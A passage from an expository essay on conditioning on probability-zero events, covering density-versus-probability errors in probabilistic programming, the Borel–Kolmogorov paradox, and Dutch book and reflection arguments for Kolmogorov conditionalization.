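In this example, dividing both weights by their total also gives the right answer, but only because the factor is the same at 2 and −2. Suppose instead that X is uniform between −10 and 10, and a faulty gauge shows 2X when X is positive and −X when it is negative. A reading of 2 means that X is either 1 or −2. The prior density is the same at both, so an agent that ignored the factor would give each a probability of 1/2. But a narrow interval of readings around 2 corresponds to an interval half as wide around 1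 as around −2, so the correct probabilities are 1/3 for 1 and 2/3 for −2.

*The Base Measure Problem and its Solution* (Radul and Alexeev, 2020) describes a similar mistake in software that transforms distributions. In its example, a point is chosen uniformly on a circle of radius 1, so the density is 1/(2π) per unit of length along the circle. The software then stretches the plane by a factor of 2 in one direction and 20 in the other. Areas grow by a factor of 40, so the standard correction divides the density by 40 everywhere. This makes the total probability on the resulting ellipse about 0.32 instead of 1. The software should have corrected for the change in length along the curve, which varies from point to point.

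### Comparing a probability with a density

Suppose one hypothesis says that a displacement Y is exactly 0, and a rival says that Y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. They start out equally probable, and the agent observes Y = 0. The first hypothesis gives this observation a probability of 1. The rival gives it probability zero, but a density of about 0.4 per metre. If the agent puts the 1 and the density into Bayes' rule as if they were the same kind of number, its conclusion depends on the unit of length:

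| Unit | Density at 0 under the rival | Posterior of "exactly 0" |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 399 | 0.0025 |
| Metres | 0.399 | 0.71 |
| Centimetres | 0.00399 | 0.996 |

The agent can avoid this by comparing the probability of the same interval under each hypothesis. If the reading gives the true displacement rounded to the nearest millimetre, "0" has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and about 0.0004 under the rival. The odds are then about 2,500 to 1 in favour of "exactly 0", whatever the unit. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a millimetre gives 25,000 to 1, and the odds grow without limit as the rounding becomes finer. Radul and Alexeev reach the same conclusion for distributions on points, curves and surfaces by comparing the probabilities of small balls around two outcomes. As the balls shrink, the ratio of these probabilities grows without limit in favour of the outcome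 whose probability lies on the lower-dimensional set.

A hypothesis that fixes an exact value is not a problem in itself. If the instrument's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, both hypotheses give the reading a probability density. A reading of 0 then favours "exactly 0" by about 10 to 1, and the unit cancels in the ratio of the two densities.

Mixing densities with probabilities can give a wrong answer even when the evidence has positive probability. In another of Saad's examples, a fair coin decides how a program generates Z. After tails, Z is uniform between 0 and 1, and after heads, Z is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The observation Z = 1 has probability 1/4, all of it from heads, so the ratio formula gives heads a posterior of 1. But an agent that combines the density under tails, which is 1, with the probability under heads, which is 1/2,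 gives heads a posterior of only 1/3.

### Soft conditioning in probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is a computer program that draws random numbers and has "observe" statements for recording data. Stan, Pyro, PyMC and Gen are major languages for writing such programs, and according to Saad they all use soft conditioning. In the simplest method, each run of the program starts with a weight of 1. At every observe statement, the system multiplies the weight by the probability of the recorded value if it is discrete, or by its density if it is continuous. It then estimates posterior averages as weighted averages over many runs.

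*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) explains soft conditioning on discrete data as a faster form of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling simulates the data and throws away runs that don't match what was seen. If a run has a 1 per cent chance of matching, soft conditioning keeps it with a weight of 0.01, which gives the same average in the long run. For continuous data, rejection sampling would throw away every run, so soft conditioning uses the density as the weight instead of the probability. As long as all runs observe the same continuous variables, this is the density form of Bayes' rule, and most ordinary statistical models are of this kind.

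Updating with densities goes wrong when different runs of a program observe different things. One of Jacobs's programs draws a person's height from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5. It then tosses a fair coin and, on only one of the two results, observes a measurement of 2.0 metres with a standard error of 0.1. Jacobs ran the program in the language Anglican and got an average height of about 1.81 metres. With all the lengths in centimetres, the average was about 170 centimetres, or 1.70 metres.

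Runs without a measurement keep their weight of 1. Runs with a measurement are weighted by a density, which averages about 0.66 per metre, or 0.0066 per centimetre. Runs with a measurement therefore make up about 40 per cent of the total weight when the program uses metres, but less than 1 per cent when it uses centimetres. This example does not arise in Stan, because Stan does not allow a program to branch at random in this way.

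Observing an exact function of a random quantity causes a different problem. If a user conditions on X² = 4, some systems draw values of X from the prior and give them all a weight of zero, without reporting an error. Others make the user add artificial noise, for example by treating 4 as a measurement of X² with a standard deviation of 0.001. Saad objects that this changes the model. The noise does introduce the missing factor of 1/4, so a small amount of noise has little effect on the posterior. But only about one in 18,500 values drawn from the prior has a square within 0.001 of 4, so a system that simply samples from the prior wastes nearly all its samples.

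Jacobs does not consider these problems a "show-stopper", since users can treat the observe statement as a way of multiplying weights and avoid programs that make no statistical sense. That is fair for users who can recognise such programs, but the height program returned a believable number in both units, so its output alone would not have revealed the error.

Several authors have proposed repairs. Radul and Alexeev's software would store the dimension along with each density, so that it never treats a probability and a density as comparable. *Applied Measure Theory for Probabilistic Modeling* (Scherrer and Schauer, 2021) presents a Julia library that keeps track of what each density is relative to. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) presents an inference algorithm that handles mixtures of discrete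 and continuous quantities and can condition on events of probability zero. Jacobs has the programmer specify an interval around each observation and lets the intervals shrink.

Saad instead requires each program to declare a single observed quantity, which can be a list of numbers, and derives a version of Bayes' rule that includes the change-of-variable factor. The derivation uses disintegration, which splits a distribution into one piece for each possible observation. The method handles X² = 4 and the mixture of a probability and a density, but Saad knows of no existing language that fully supports it.

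### The dispute over conditional densities

Mosegaard and Curtis (2024), in *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems*, make a much broader complaint. They write that "the notion of conditional densities is inadmissible" and reject Bayes' theorem itself for continuous quantities.

In their simplest example, waves travel through two blocks of material at unknown speeds v₁ and v₂. After some travel-time measurements, the posterior density is constant over a range of speeds. The agent then learns that the two speeds are equal. Setting v₂ = v₁ in the density gives a constant density for the common speed v. But the agent could have described the blocks by their slownesses, 1/v₁ and 1/v₂. If it converts the density to slownesses, sets them equal and converts back, it gets a density for v proportional to v². With speeds between 1 and 2, the probability that v is above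 1.5 is 0.50 in the first calculation and 0.66 in the second.

The two calculations correspond to different narrow strips around the line v₁ = v₂. If the slownesses must differ by less than a tiny amount, the speeds can differ by more when they are high, so high speeds get more weight. This is a case of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which different ways of approaching the same zero-probability event give different conditional probabilities.

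Yan and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule conditions on a variable, such as a travel time, and never on a bare event like this one. It therefore gives a family of posteriors, one for each value the variable could take. An agent that believes the blocks have the same speed should start with a model with only one speed, and an agent that is unsure should give equal speeds a positive prior probability.

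This is a good defence of updating on measured data, but it doesn't help an agent that learns only that v₁ = v₂. The difference in speeds and the difference in slownesses are both zero when the speeds are equal, but conditioning on the first gives a constant density, while conditioning on the second gives one proportional to v². The agent still needs a reason to choose one variable over the other.

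Mosegaard and Curtis also claim that changing the scale of the data changes the results of standard methods. In one example, the best estimate of the size of the measurement error is 0.47, 1.03 or 1.5, depending on whether the agent works with a reading d, its tangent or its square. In another, switching from Cartesian to spherical coordinates changes the evidence from about 2 to 1 in favour of a two-parameter model to about 3 to 2 in favour of a one-parameter model.

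Yan and colleagues found a mistake in how Mosegaard and Curtis handle a change of scale. Such a change multiplies the likelihood by a factor that depends only on the observed data, so the factor is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. Mosegaard and Curtis instead calculate it at the value each hypothesis predicts. Suppose the reading is 1.5, the error is uniform up to 0.4 either way, and two hypotheses predict 1.2 and 1.4. The reading is equally probable under both. Changing to the tangent scale multiplies both likelihoods by cos²(1.5), so they remain equal. Using cos²(1.2) for the first hypothesis and cos²(1.4) for the second would favour the first by about 4.5 to 1, although the agent has learned nothing new.

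They are right, however, that the peak of a posterior density depends on the scale. After the 4-minute wait for a bus, the density for the rate peaks at 1/3 per minute, which corresponds to an average wait of 3 minutes, but the density for the average wait peaks at 1.5 minutes. An agent that takes the peak as its best guess will therefore give different answers on the two scales, while one that maximises expected utility will not, because the probabilities and averages it uses are the same on both.

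In their response to the note, Mosegaard and Curtis (2026) accept that conditioning on a variable is mathematically consistent. But they say it is not "physically" consistent, because a choice of mathematics should never add information about the world. They also repeat the calculation with the tangent scale, again using the predicted value in the factor.

Their new example is a planet on which meteorites land uniformly over the surface. An observer reports that one family of meteorites will land somewhere on a particular great circle (a circle that cuts the planet in half), but doesn't know where. They argue that the number of impacts per kilometre must be constant along the circle, whichever coordinates or variable the agent uses. But whether meteorites with similar orbits land evenly along a circle depends on those orbits and doesn't follow from a uniform distribution over the whole surface.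 The agent needs either a separate assumption about this family or an account of how the observer learned that it would land on the circle.

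## How one zero-probability event can give two answers

The meteorite example is close to the original form of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which Joseph Bertrand raised in the nineteenth century, Émile Borel took up in 1909 and Kolmogorov discussed in 1933. A point lands uniformly at random on a sphere, so the probability of any region is proportional to its area. An agent learns that the point lies on a particular great circle and wants to know where on the circle it is. A circle has no area, so the ratio formula gives no value, and two reasonable calculations give different distributions.

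### The great circle

The agent can describe each point by its latitude φ and its longitude. Under the uniform distribution, the two are independent. The longitude has constant density, and the latitude has density ½ cos φ (with φ in radians), because circles of latitude get shorter towards the poles in proportion to cos φ.

Suppose the agent draws its map so that the great circle is the equator. Learning that the latitude is 0 doesn't change the distribution of the longitude, so the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. But the agent could also put the poles on the circle, which then consists of two opposite meridians. Learning the longitude doesn't change the distribution of the latitude, so the density along the same circle is proportional to the cosine of the latitude. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk,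 2025) compares the probabilities that the point lies within 30° of the second map's equator, which are 1/3 under the uniform distribution and 1/2 under the cosine distribution.

The two calculations use different thin regions around the circle. A band around an equator has the same width all the way round, while a wedge between two nearby meridians narrows towards the poles. At latitude 60°, the wedge is half as wide as at the equator.

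Myrvold gives a good argument for the non-uniform answer, though many people feel that only the uniform one can be right. About 71 per cent of the sphere's surface is closer to the equator than to a pole. If the point were uniformly distributed along every meridian, the probability of being closer to the equator would be 1/2 on each, so the average over all meridians would be 1/2 instead of 0.71. The distribution could still be uniform on one chosen meridian, since a single meridian has no effect on the average.

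### Two equal numbers

In a simpler case without geometry, two numbers X and Y are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent learns that X = Y. How probable is it that X is above 1/2?

If the agent conditions on the difference Y − X being 0, the joint density of X and the difference is 1 at every x, so X is uniform and the probability that X is above 1/2 is 1/2. If it conditions on the ratio R = Y/X being 1, a small change in R changes Y = RX by x times as much, so the joint density of X and R at R = 1 is x. Dividing by its integral, 1/2, gives X the density 2x, so the probability that X is above 1/2 is 3/4.

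Other ways of writing the same event give other answers:

| Condition | Density of X | Probability that X is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y − X = 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| √Y − √X = 0 | 1.5√x | 0.65 |
| Y/X = 1 | 2x | 0.75 |
| 1/Y − 1/X = 0 | 3x² | 0.875 |

With Y² − X² = 0, the density would have to be proportional to 1/x, which has an infinite integral. If the agent instead conditions on Y² − X² being within ε of 0 and lets ε shrink, the probability that X is above 1/2 falls to 0. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, cite a paper whose title is *The Conditional Distribution of X given X = Y Can Be Almost Anything!*

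These different answers affect what the agent should buy. Suppose a ticket costs 0.60 and pays 1 if X is above 1/2. An agent that conditions on the difference expects to lose 0.10 and should refuse, while one that conditions on the ratio expects to gain 0.15 and should buy. An agent whose answer depends on the wording could buy the ticket for 0.70 when someone mentions the ratio and sell it for 0.55 when someone mentions the difference, losing 0.15 whatever X is.

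Each answer is correct for a different way of selecting cases. If someone generates many pairs and keeps those whose two values differ by less than 0.01, X is above 1/2 in half of them. If they instead keep the pairs whose ratio is within 1 per cent of 1, X is above 1/2 in 74.9 per cent of them.

### Leaving the probability undefined

Kolmogorov concluded that a conditional probability given an isolated null event is "inadmissible". On his view, the agent can have a distribution on the great circle only if it treats the circle as one member of a family, such as all the meridians through two given poles. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel also wanted to know how the agent would carry out the measurement, and wanted events of positive probability that approximate the family. The paper argues that something like this extra demand is necessary to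 rule out nonsense.

Myrvold also prefers to leave these probabilities undefined. He argues that the probability of A given C should depend only on A and C, not on how someone describes C. If the point is simply chosen at random on the sphere, nothing in the problem favours the bands over the wedges.

He applies the same reasoning to Hájek's dart, which has landed on either 1/4 or 3/4. The probability that it landed on 1/4 seems obviously to be 1/2, but the agent could work with the square root of the dart's position, which is either 0.5 or about 0.87. The square root s has density 2s, so a short interval around 0.87 is about 1.73 times as probable as one of the same length around 0.5. This suggests a probability of about 0.37 for 1/4. To keep the answer of 1/2, the agent could insist that the points in a finite set are always equally probable, but then 1/2 and 9/10 would be equally probable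 given that the dart hit one of them, even if its distribution had a sharp peak at 1/2.

For the sphere, a symmetry requirement settles the answer. If rotations must leave all conditional probabilities unchanged, the distribution on every great circle is uniform. Myrvold accepts this as an explicit extra assumption but points out that symmetries can conflict. His example is Cian Dorr's Eternal Coin, a fair coin tossed every day through an infinite past and future. Because the tosses are independent, the probability of heads today given heads on every past day should be 1/2.

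But suppose that no day is special either. Let a be the probability of heads today given heads on every past day, and b the probability of heads today given heads on every future day. If the odds of heads on "every past day" against "every future day" are k to 1, the odds of "every past day" against "today and every future day" are k/b to 1. Tomorrow, "every past day" will mean what we now call "every past day and today", and "today and every future day" will mean what we now call "every future day". The odds between these are ka to 1. If the odds must be the same on both days, then k/b = ka, so ab = 1. Since neither a nor b can exceed 1, both are 1, and the coin is certain to land heads today.

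Myrvold avoids the conflict by conditioning only on events of positive probability. This is consistent, but an agent that has learned that X = Y must still accept or refuse the ticket if someone offers it.

### Adding what the event leaves out

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the agent should instead supply the missing information. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he wrote that "the only safe procedure is to pass to an explicitly defined limit". For X = Y, this means choosing a strip around the diagonal and letting it shrink. Jaynes also claimed that the term "great circle" is ambiguous until someone specifies a limit. Myrvold rightly objects that the circle is the same set of points whichever regions shrink to it; only the probability depends on the limit.

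An agent that follows Jaynes's advice gets a definite answer, but the advice doesn't include a way to choose the limit. If the width of the strip at x is proportional to some positive, continuous function h(x), the resulting density of X is proportional to h(x). An agent that could choose h freely could justify almost any price for the ticket.

Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei (2016), in *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, call the conflict between the two answers a pseudo-paradox. They argue that if the answers differed only by a change of coordinates, that change would have to turn one family of circles into the other. They prove that no relabelling can do this, because all the meridians meet at the poles while the parallel circles never meet. The two distributions are therefore answers to different questions. Gyenis et al. also explain why the cosine answer is reasonable. An algorithm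 that placed points evenly along every meridian would crowd them near the poles, so the points would not be uniform on the sphere.

Their conclusion is right, but the proof depends heavily on the two poles, which together have probability zero. Without the poles, the meridians don't meet either. The lines on which Y/X is constant also don't meet if we leave out the corner where X and Y are both 0, yet conditioning on the ratio and on the difference still gives different answers. Having different neighbours for the circle or diagonal in the two families is enough to cause this. Gyenis and colleagues also concede that if the agent considers only one circle and its complement, the uniform distribution on the sphere doesn't determine any distribution on the circle. An agent that knows only that X = Y is in the same position, and still has to find out which question it should answer.

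In *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, Rescorla (2015) compares the paradox to Frege's puzzles about identity. Someone can rationally believe one thing about the morning star and another about the evening star, although both are Venus. Rescorla argues that how an agent represents an event can similarly have a rational influence on the agent's probabilities. This argument works well for an agent that hasn't noticed that the two descriptions pick out the same event. It is less convincing for one that knows X = Y exactly when Y/X = 1, since that agent could see that its two prices for the ticket expose it to a sure loss.

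The comparison also covers only degrees of belief. Meehan and Zhang (2020) show in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* that the paradox also arises for physical chances, whichever formal theory of conditional probability one prefers. The chance that a collision goes one way or another presumably doesn't depend on how anyone thinks about it.

### Jacobs's interval widths

Jacobs built Jaynes's advice into a programming language. In this language, every exact observation of a continuous quantity comes with an interval width, written as a multiple of ε, which stands for a quantity shrinking to zero. The weight of a run has the form rεⁿ, where r is an ordinary number and n counts the shrinking intervals. To multiply two weights, the system multiplies their r values and adds their n values. To add two weights with the same n, it adds their r values. To add two weights with different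 n, it keeps only the one with the smaller n, because the other becomes negligible as ε shrinks.

The powers of ε cancel out of the final weighted averages. Jacobs proves that the result equals the limit as the intervals shrink, provided the calculation never divides by zero. Here ε is only a tool for calculating limits, so the agent doesn't need infinitesimal degrees of belief.

Jacobs's height program measured a person only if a coin landed a certain way, and the average changed with the unit of length. In the new language, runs without a measurement have a weight of 1 and runs with one have a weight that is a multiple of ε. Only runs without a measurement therefore affect the average, which is 1.70 metres whichever unit the program uses. The ratio formula gives the same average, because the event "no measurement, or a measurement of exactly 2.0 metres" has probability 1/2, all of it from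 runs without a measurement.

The language can also express both answers for X = Y. If the program observes Y in an interval of width ε around X, every run has the same weight, so X is uniform. If the width is xε, where x is the value of X in that run, each run has a weight proportional to x, so X has density 2x.

The widths can affect the answer a lot. Another of Jacobs's programs flips a coin to choose whether to measure a person's height, with a result of 2.0 metres, or their weight, with a result of 90 kilograms. The observed values have densities of about 0.66 per metre and 0.0106 per kilogram. With widths of 1 centimetre and 1 kilogram, the probability that the program measured height is 0.38. Narrowing the weight width to 0.1 kilograms raises it to 0.86. Saad objects that the widths are arbitrary. They would be if the programmer made them up, but they can come from the measuring instrument.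 A scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram shows "90" about ten times as often as one that rounds to the nearest 0.1 kilograms shows "90.0".

Saad also proves that the events in this program are not the possible results of any single experiment. Different results of one experiment can't occur together, but "height 2.0 or weight 90" and "height 1.0 or weight 90" both occur if the coin selects weight and the scale shows 90. In practice, an agent would usually know which instrument it had used and could avoid the problem by including that in its evidence.

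### Saad's proof about limits

Saad's main objection applies to any attempt to define a new probability for every event as a limit. Let E₁, E₂, E₃, … be events of positive probability, each contained in the one before, that shrink to a null event E. Suppose the agent sets its new probability for each event A to the limit of P(A | Eₙ) as n grows.

The new probability of E is then 0, because P(E given Eₙ) is 0 for every n. But the new probability of each Eₖ is 1, because all the later events in the sequence lie inside it. E occurs exactly when all of the Eₖ occur, so countable additivity requires E to have probability 1. No countably additive probability can therefore match the limits for every event. In the X = Y example, the agent would be certain that X and Y differ by less than any given positive amount, but would give probability zero to their being equal, even though it has just learned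 that they are.

This rules out a literal reading of the limit rule, but the agent can use limits more selectively. As the strips around the diagonal shrink, the distribution of X converges, so the agent can adopt the limiting distribution for X and set Y equal to X. Trésor and Lukashchuk describe a limit of this kind, due to Tjur, based on the averages of continuous quantities instead of the probability of every event. Saad himself accepts limits when the events are the possible values of one observed quantity.

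### What a real sensor settles

Real instruments round, so a report that two quantities are equal covers a region of possible true values, and the ratio formula applies. If a device can detect any difference above 0.01, this error region is a strip of constant width and the ticket is worth 0.50. If the device is accurate to 1 per cent of the reading, the region is a wedge and the ticket is worth about 0.75. Bungert and Wacker propose a default formula based on ordinary distance, which gives the constant strip. But according to Trésor and Lukashchuk, they switch to the answer given by the wedge when the instrument measures a ratio.

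The way a computer stores numbers matters for the same reason. Suppose it truncates X and Y to a limited number of binary digits, and the stored values are equal. If it keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, the stored values are evenly spaced and the probability that X is at least 1/2 is 1/2. Floating-point storage keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the spacing halves below 1/2, halves again below 1/4, and so on. The probability is then exactly 3/4, however many digits the computer keeps.

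An agent may not know which kind of instrument produced the report. If it thought, before the report, that the 0.01 device and the 1 per cent device were equally likely to be in use, it should now favour the first, because that device reports "equal" about twice as often as the second. It should therefore give 1/2 about twice as much weight as 3/4, which makes the probability about 0.58 rather than the plain average of 0.625.

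Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated the effect of an instrument's error region. In each trial, they gave an object a random orientation and kept the result only if an instrument found its compass direction close to a chosen value. In one version, the instrument measured an angle in space, as a camera might. In the other, it read the compass angle directly from the axis on which the object turned. When the object points steeply upwards, a small angle in space corresponds to a large change in compass angle, so they kept more of these trials in the first version.

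A second sensor then gave a noisy reading of the full orientation, and the simulation calculated a 90 per cent interval for how far the object was tilted up or down. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the intervals had the right coverage when the analysis assumed the error region of the instrument in use and the wrong coverage when it assumed the other region, so neither region was correct in general. The difference disappeared when the second sensor had very little noise.

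When nobody knows the shape of the errors, data can sometimes help choose between the candidates. Some rocks carry two overlapping magnetisations, from which geologists can infer only that the ancient magnetic field pointed somewhere along a great circle. Trésor and Lukashchuk compared different ways of measuring distance from the circle by how well they predicted held-out measurements. Accounting for the geometry beat the standard density formula at 7 of 11 sites, but it raised the predicted density of the data by only about 2 per cent on average. They consider the data set too small for a general conclusion.

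Myrvold doubts that an agent with limited powers of discrimination ever needs more than finitely many possible results. That is a fair point about instruments, but an agent could also learn that X = Y from a law of nature, which involves no error region. As with the two blocks of material, Yan and colleagues would advise giving X = Y a positive prior probability. The ratio formula then gives an answer, but only once the agent has decided how X would be distributed if the law held. The original uniform distribution of X and Y doesn't determine this.

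## Conditioning on a variable instead of an event

An agent that learns only that X = Y gets several different conditional probabilities because the event belongs to several families, such as the possible values of X − Y or of X/Y. In Kolmogorov's theory, the agent specifies the family beforehand by stating which variable it will observe. The theory then gives the agent's probabilities after every possible result at once.

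### The integral equation

The faulty gauge from earlier measures a quantity X, which is uniform between −10 and 10. It shows 2X when X is positive and −X when X is negative. The agent will learn the reading R, so it will learn whether events such as "R is below 5" occurred. It will also learn whether any event built from these by negation and "or", used countably many times, occurred. Together, these events form a σ-field, which is a family of events closed under those operations.

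Let A be the event that X is positive. A conditional probability for A given R is a function q that satisfies two conditions. It depends only on what the agent learns, so an agent that knows the reading r can work out q(r). And for every set B of readings (strictly, every set simple enough to have a probability), it satisfies the integral equation

P(A and R in B) = ∫_B q(r) dP_R(r),

where P_R is the distribution of the reading. The right-hand side adds up the new probabilities of A over the readings in B, weighting each by how probable readings near it are. When there are only finitely many readings, this is the familiar rule that an event's probability is the weighted average of its conditional probabilities.

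The value of q(r) is 1 for readings above 10, which can only come from positive values of X, and 1/3 for readings below 10. A reading below 10 occurs when X lies between −10 and 5, which has probability 3/4. Multiplying this by 1/3 gives 1/4, the probability that X lies between 0 and 5, whereas multiplying it by 1/2 would give 3/8. The same check works for any narrower range of readings. The equation therefore gives the right answer even though X and R have no joint density.

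Such a function always exists. If the probability that R is in B is zero, then so is the probability of "A and R in B". By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, the second distribution therefore has a density relative to the first, and that density is q.

The function is unique only up to a null set. Suppose that q and q′ both satisfy the equation, and let B be the set of readings at which q is larger. The two functions have the same integral over B even though q is larger throughout it, so B must have probability zero. By the same argument, so does the set where q′ is larger. Conversely, an agent can change q at the single reading 2, or on any other null set, and the equation will still hold.

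### Regular conditional distributions and disintegration

An agent needs new probabilities for every event, and these must be consistent with one another. Each event has its own function q, whose values are arbitrary on some null set of readings. With uncountably many events, these null sets could together cover every reading. A regular conditional distribution is a choice of functions for which the new probabilities form a countably additive probability assignment at every reading. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015), in *On Computability and Disintegration*, call the same object a disintegration, a map from each possible result to a distribution such that averaging these distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the results, gives the original distribution.

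A regular conditional distribution always exists when the possibilities form a Borel space, meaning that one can code them as numbers between 0 and 1 in a well-behaved way. This covers lists of real numbers and infinite sequences of coin tosses. The standard counterexamples all use a set so irregular that its length is undefined.

*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) derives the earlier rules as special cases. If a variable Y takes the value y with positive probability, choosing B = {y} turns the integral equation into P(A and Y = y) = q(y) × P(Y = y), which is the ratio formula. If an unknown θ and the data Y have a joint density f(θ, y), the density form of Bayes' rule defines q(y) as the integral of f(θ, y) over θ in A, divided by the marginal density f(y). Multiplying q(y) by f(y) and integrating over B gives the probability that θ is in A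 and Y is in B, as the equation requires.

The theory also covers models without suitable densities, such as the Dirichlet process, a prior that statisticians use when the unknown is an entire probability distribution. After a single draw from that distribution, there is no density with which to apply Bayes' rule, but a well-behaved conditional distribution exists.

### Rescorla's Dutch book theorem

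Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, argues that an agent's new probabilities should satisfy the integral equation because any other plan for updating exposes the agent to a sure loss. He assumes that the agent's beliefs are countably additive and that it will learn which events in a given family occurred. Its plan assigns a full set of new probabilities to each possible result and depends only on what it learns. The agent accepts every bet that has an expected gain of zero or more by its current beliefs. A bookmaker knows the plan, learns what the agent learns, and may offer finitely many bets before the result and finitely many after it.

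Suppose that the agent plans to give "X is positive" a probability of 1/2 after any reading below 10, because it forgets that the gauge stretches positive values. Before the reading, the bookmaker asks it to sell a ticket for 1/3 that pays 1 if X is positive, with the sale cancelled if the reading is above 10. By the agent's own prior, this price is fair. If the reading is below 10, the bookmaker then offers to sell it an identical ticket for 1/2, which its new beliefs also make fair. It has sold at 1/3 and bought at 1/2, so it loses 1/6 whether X is positive or not. A side bet, also fair beforehand, spreads the loss over the remaining readings:

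| Agent's net gain | Reading below 10 | Reading above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | −1/6 | 0 |
| Side bet | +1/24 | −1/8 |
| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 |

The general proof has the same structure. If a plan violates the integral equation for some event A, it gives A too high or too low a probability on a set of results with positive probability. The bookmaker trades tickets on A whenever the result falls in this set. The price of the first ticket can depend on the result. For the bus, the agent could agree to trade a ticket on "the rate is below 0.5" at whatever price the density rule gives for the observed wait, which is 0.58 after 4 minutes. The integral equation guarantees that the agent considers this whole schedule of prices fair before it starts waiting.

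The converse theorem says that no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent that updates by a regular conditional distribution. Suppose one could, and suppose the agent promises now to accept whatever bet he offers later, provided the bet is acceptable to it then. Rescorla proves that, for this agent, the promise's present expected value equals the average of the expected values the agent foresees the promise having later. None of these is negative, because the agent accepts only acceptable bets, so the promise has an expected value of at least zero. The first bet also has an expected value of at least zero, and so does the combination. But a Dutch book loses money with positive probability and has no chance of a gain, so its expected value is negative, which is a contradiction.

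These theorems don't constrain the agent's plan on null sets. Suppose the agent follows the correct plan except at the reading 2, where it gives "X is positive" a probability of 0.9. A bookmaker can make it lose 0.9 − 1/3, or about 0.57, if the reading is exactly 2. He can't spread the loss to the other readings, because the agent would lose money on the necessary side bet with probability 1, and no finite prize at the reading 2 would make that bet fair. Rescorla doesn't count this as a defect, since the agent is certain beforehand that it won't lose.

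The theorems show that other plans are bad for an agent that bets, but he doesn't claim they show that such plans are epistemically irrational.

### An argument from reflection

We can also reach the integral equation from Bas van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions it foresees it might come to hold. We can apply the principle separately to each set of results with positive probability. For example, the prior probability that X is positive given a reading below 10 is 1/3, so the agent may not plan to move to 1/2 at every such reading.

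To get the full equation, we can divide the results in any set B into bands within which the planned probability of A varies by at most 0.001. In each band of positive probability, the prior probability of A given the band must lie in the same range. Summing over the bands, we find that the two sides of the integral equation differ by at most 0.001. Since we can make the bands as narrow as we like, the two sides are equal.

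This version doesn't need a bookmaker, but it requires the agent to be certain, after the result, which band the result fell in. The doubts about reflection also apply here. An agent that expects to be drugged or to lose its memory may reasonably hold opinions now that are outside the range of opinions it expects to hold later. The principle is much more plausible for an agent that expects only to learn a reading and react sensibly to it.

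### Agents that may be certain of a falsehood

In the original theorem the agent always learns the truth, but someone reading a gauge can misread it. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2023) extends the result to an agent that becomes certain of a possibly false reading. The bookmaker now makes the same mistake as the agent, so that the bookmaker has no advantage in information. A Dutch book must cause the agent a loss whatever the agent becomes certain of and whatever is true.

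The trick is to make the second ticket, like the first, depend on the true reading. With the faulty gauge, the agent agrees to buy the ticket for 1/2 if the true reading is below 10. If the agent misreads 2 as 3, it considers the price fair. If it misreads 2 as 12, it is certain that the purchase will be cancelled, so it has no reason to refuse. The purchase still goes ahead because the true reading is 2, and with the side bet the agent again loses 1/8. If it misreads 12 as 2, both ticket deals are cancelled and it loses 1/8 on the side bet.

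The extension covers only proper plans, under which an agent that becomes certain of a result gives that result probability 1. This restriction is mild for an agent reading a gauge but matters for some other families. The converse follows from the first converse theorem, because a book that wins whether or not the agent is mistaken also wins when the agent is right, which that theorem already rules out.

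### The posterior at the observed value

The most obvious complaint about Kolmogorov's theory is that it allows any posterior at the exact reading that occurs, just as versions of a density can differ at any single point.

Rescorla replies that the theory constrains conditional probabilities as tightly as Dutch books can. He doubts that other practical considerations would constrain them further, because differences on null sets don't affect expected values. That is true of expected values calculated before the reading, but not of those calculated after it. An agent that has just seen the reading 2 and gives "X is positive" a probability of 0.9 will pay up to 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if X is positive, while an agent with the usual plan will pay at most 0.33.

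A better reply is to require continuity, as with densities. Ackerman and colleagues prove that two versions of a conditional distribution agree at any value where both are continuous, provided that every interval around the value has positive probability. If they disagreed at that value, they would disagree throughout a small interval around it, and two versions cannot disagree on a set of positive probability. Every version that is continuous at the reading 2 gives the answer 1/3 there.

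The statistician Tue Tjur gave a condition under which limits support this choice. A value has the Tjur property if conditioning on sets of positive probability that close in on it always gives the same limiting distribution, whatever the sets' shape and even if they lie to one side of the value. Ackerman and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every possible value has this property exactly when a continuous disintegration exists. An agent with such a model can treat the reading as exact, because any sufficiently fine rounding would give nearly the same answer.

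The property fails for the faulty gauge at a reading of 10, where the probability that X is positive jumps from 1/3 to 1. The agent therefore has to know how the gauge rounds at that reading.

### Which variable the agent observed

Continuity doesn't help an agent that hasn't determined which variable it observed, because the uniform and cosine distributions on a great circle are both continuous, and so are the different answers for X = Y.

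Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001), in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, report that Kolmogorov had a second defence, beyond refusing to condition on a null event without specifying a variable. He argued that any two variables can conflict in this way only on a null set of outcomes, so the conflict is negligible at worst. They answer that the conflicts can cover all outcomes if we consider enough variables together. The two uniform numbers from the last section illustrate this. Whatever ratio r the agent observes, the event Y/X = r is the same as the event Y − rX = 0. Conditioning on the ratio gives X a density proportional to x, while conditioning on Y − rX gives it a constant density. So for every possible ratio, some other variable would have given a different answer.

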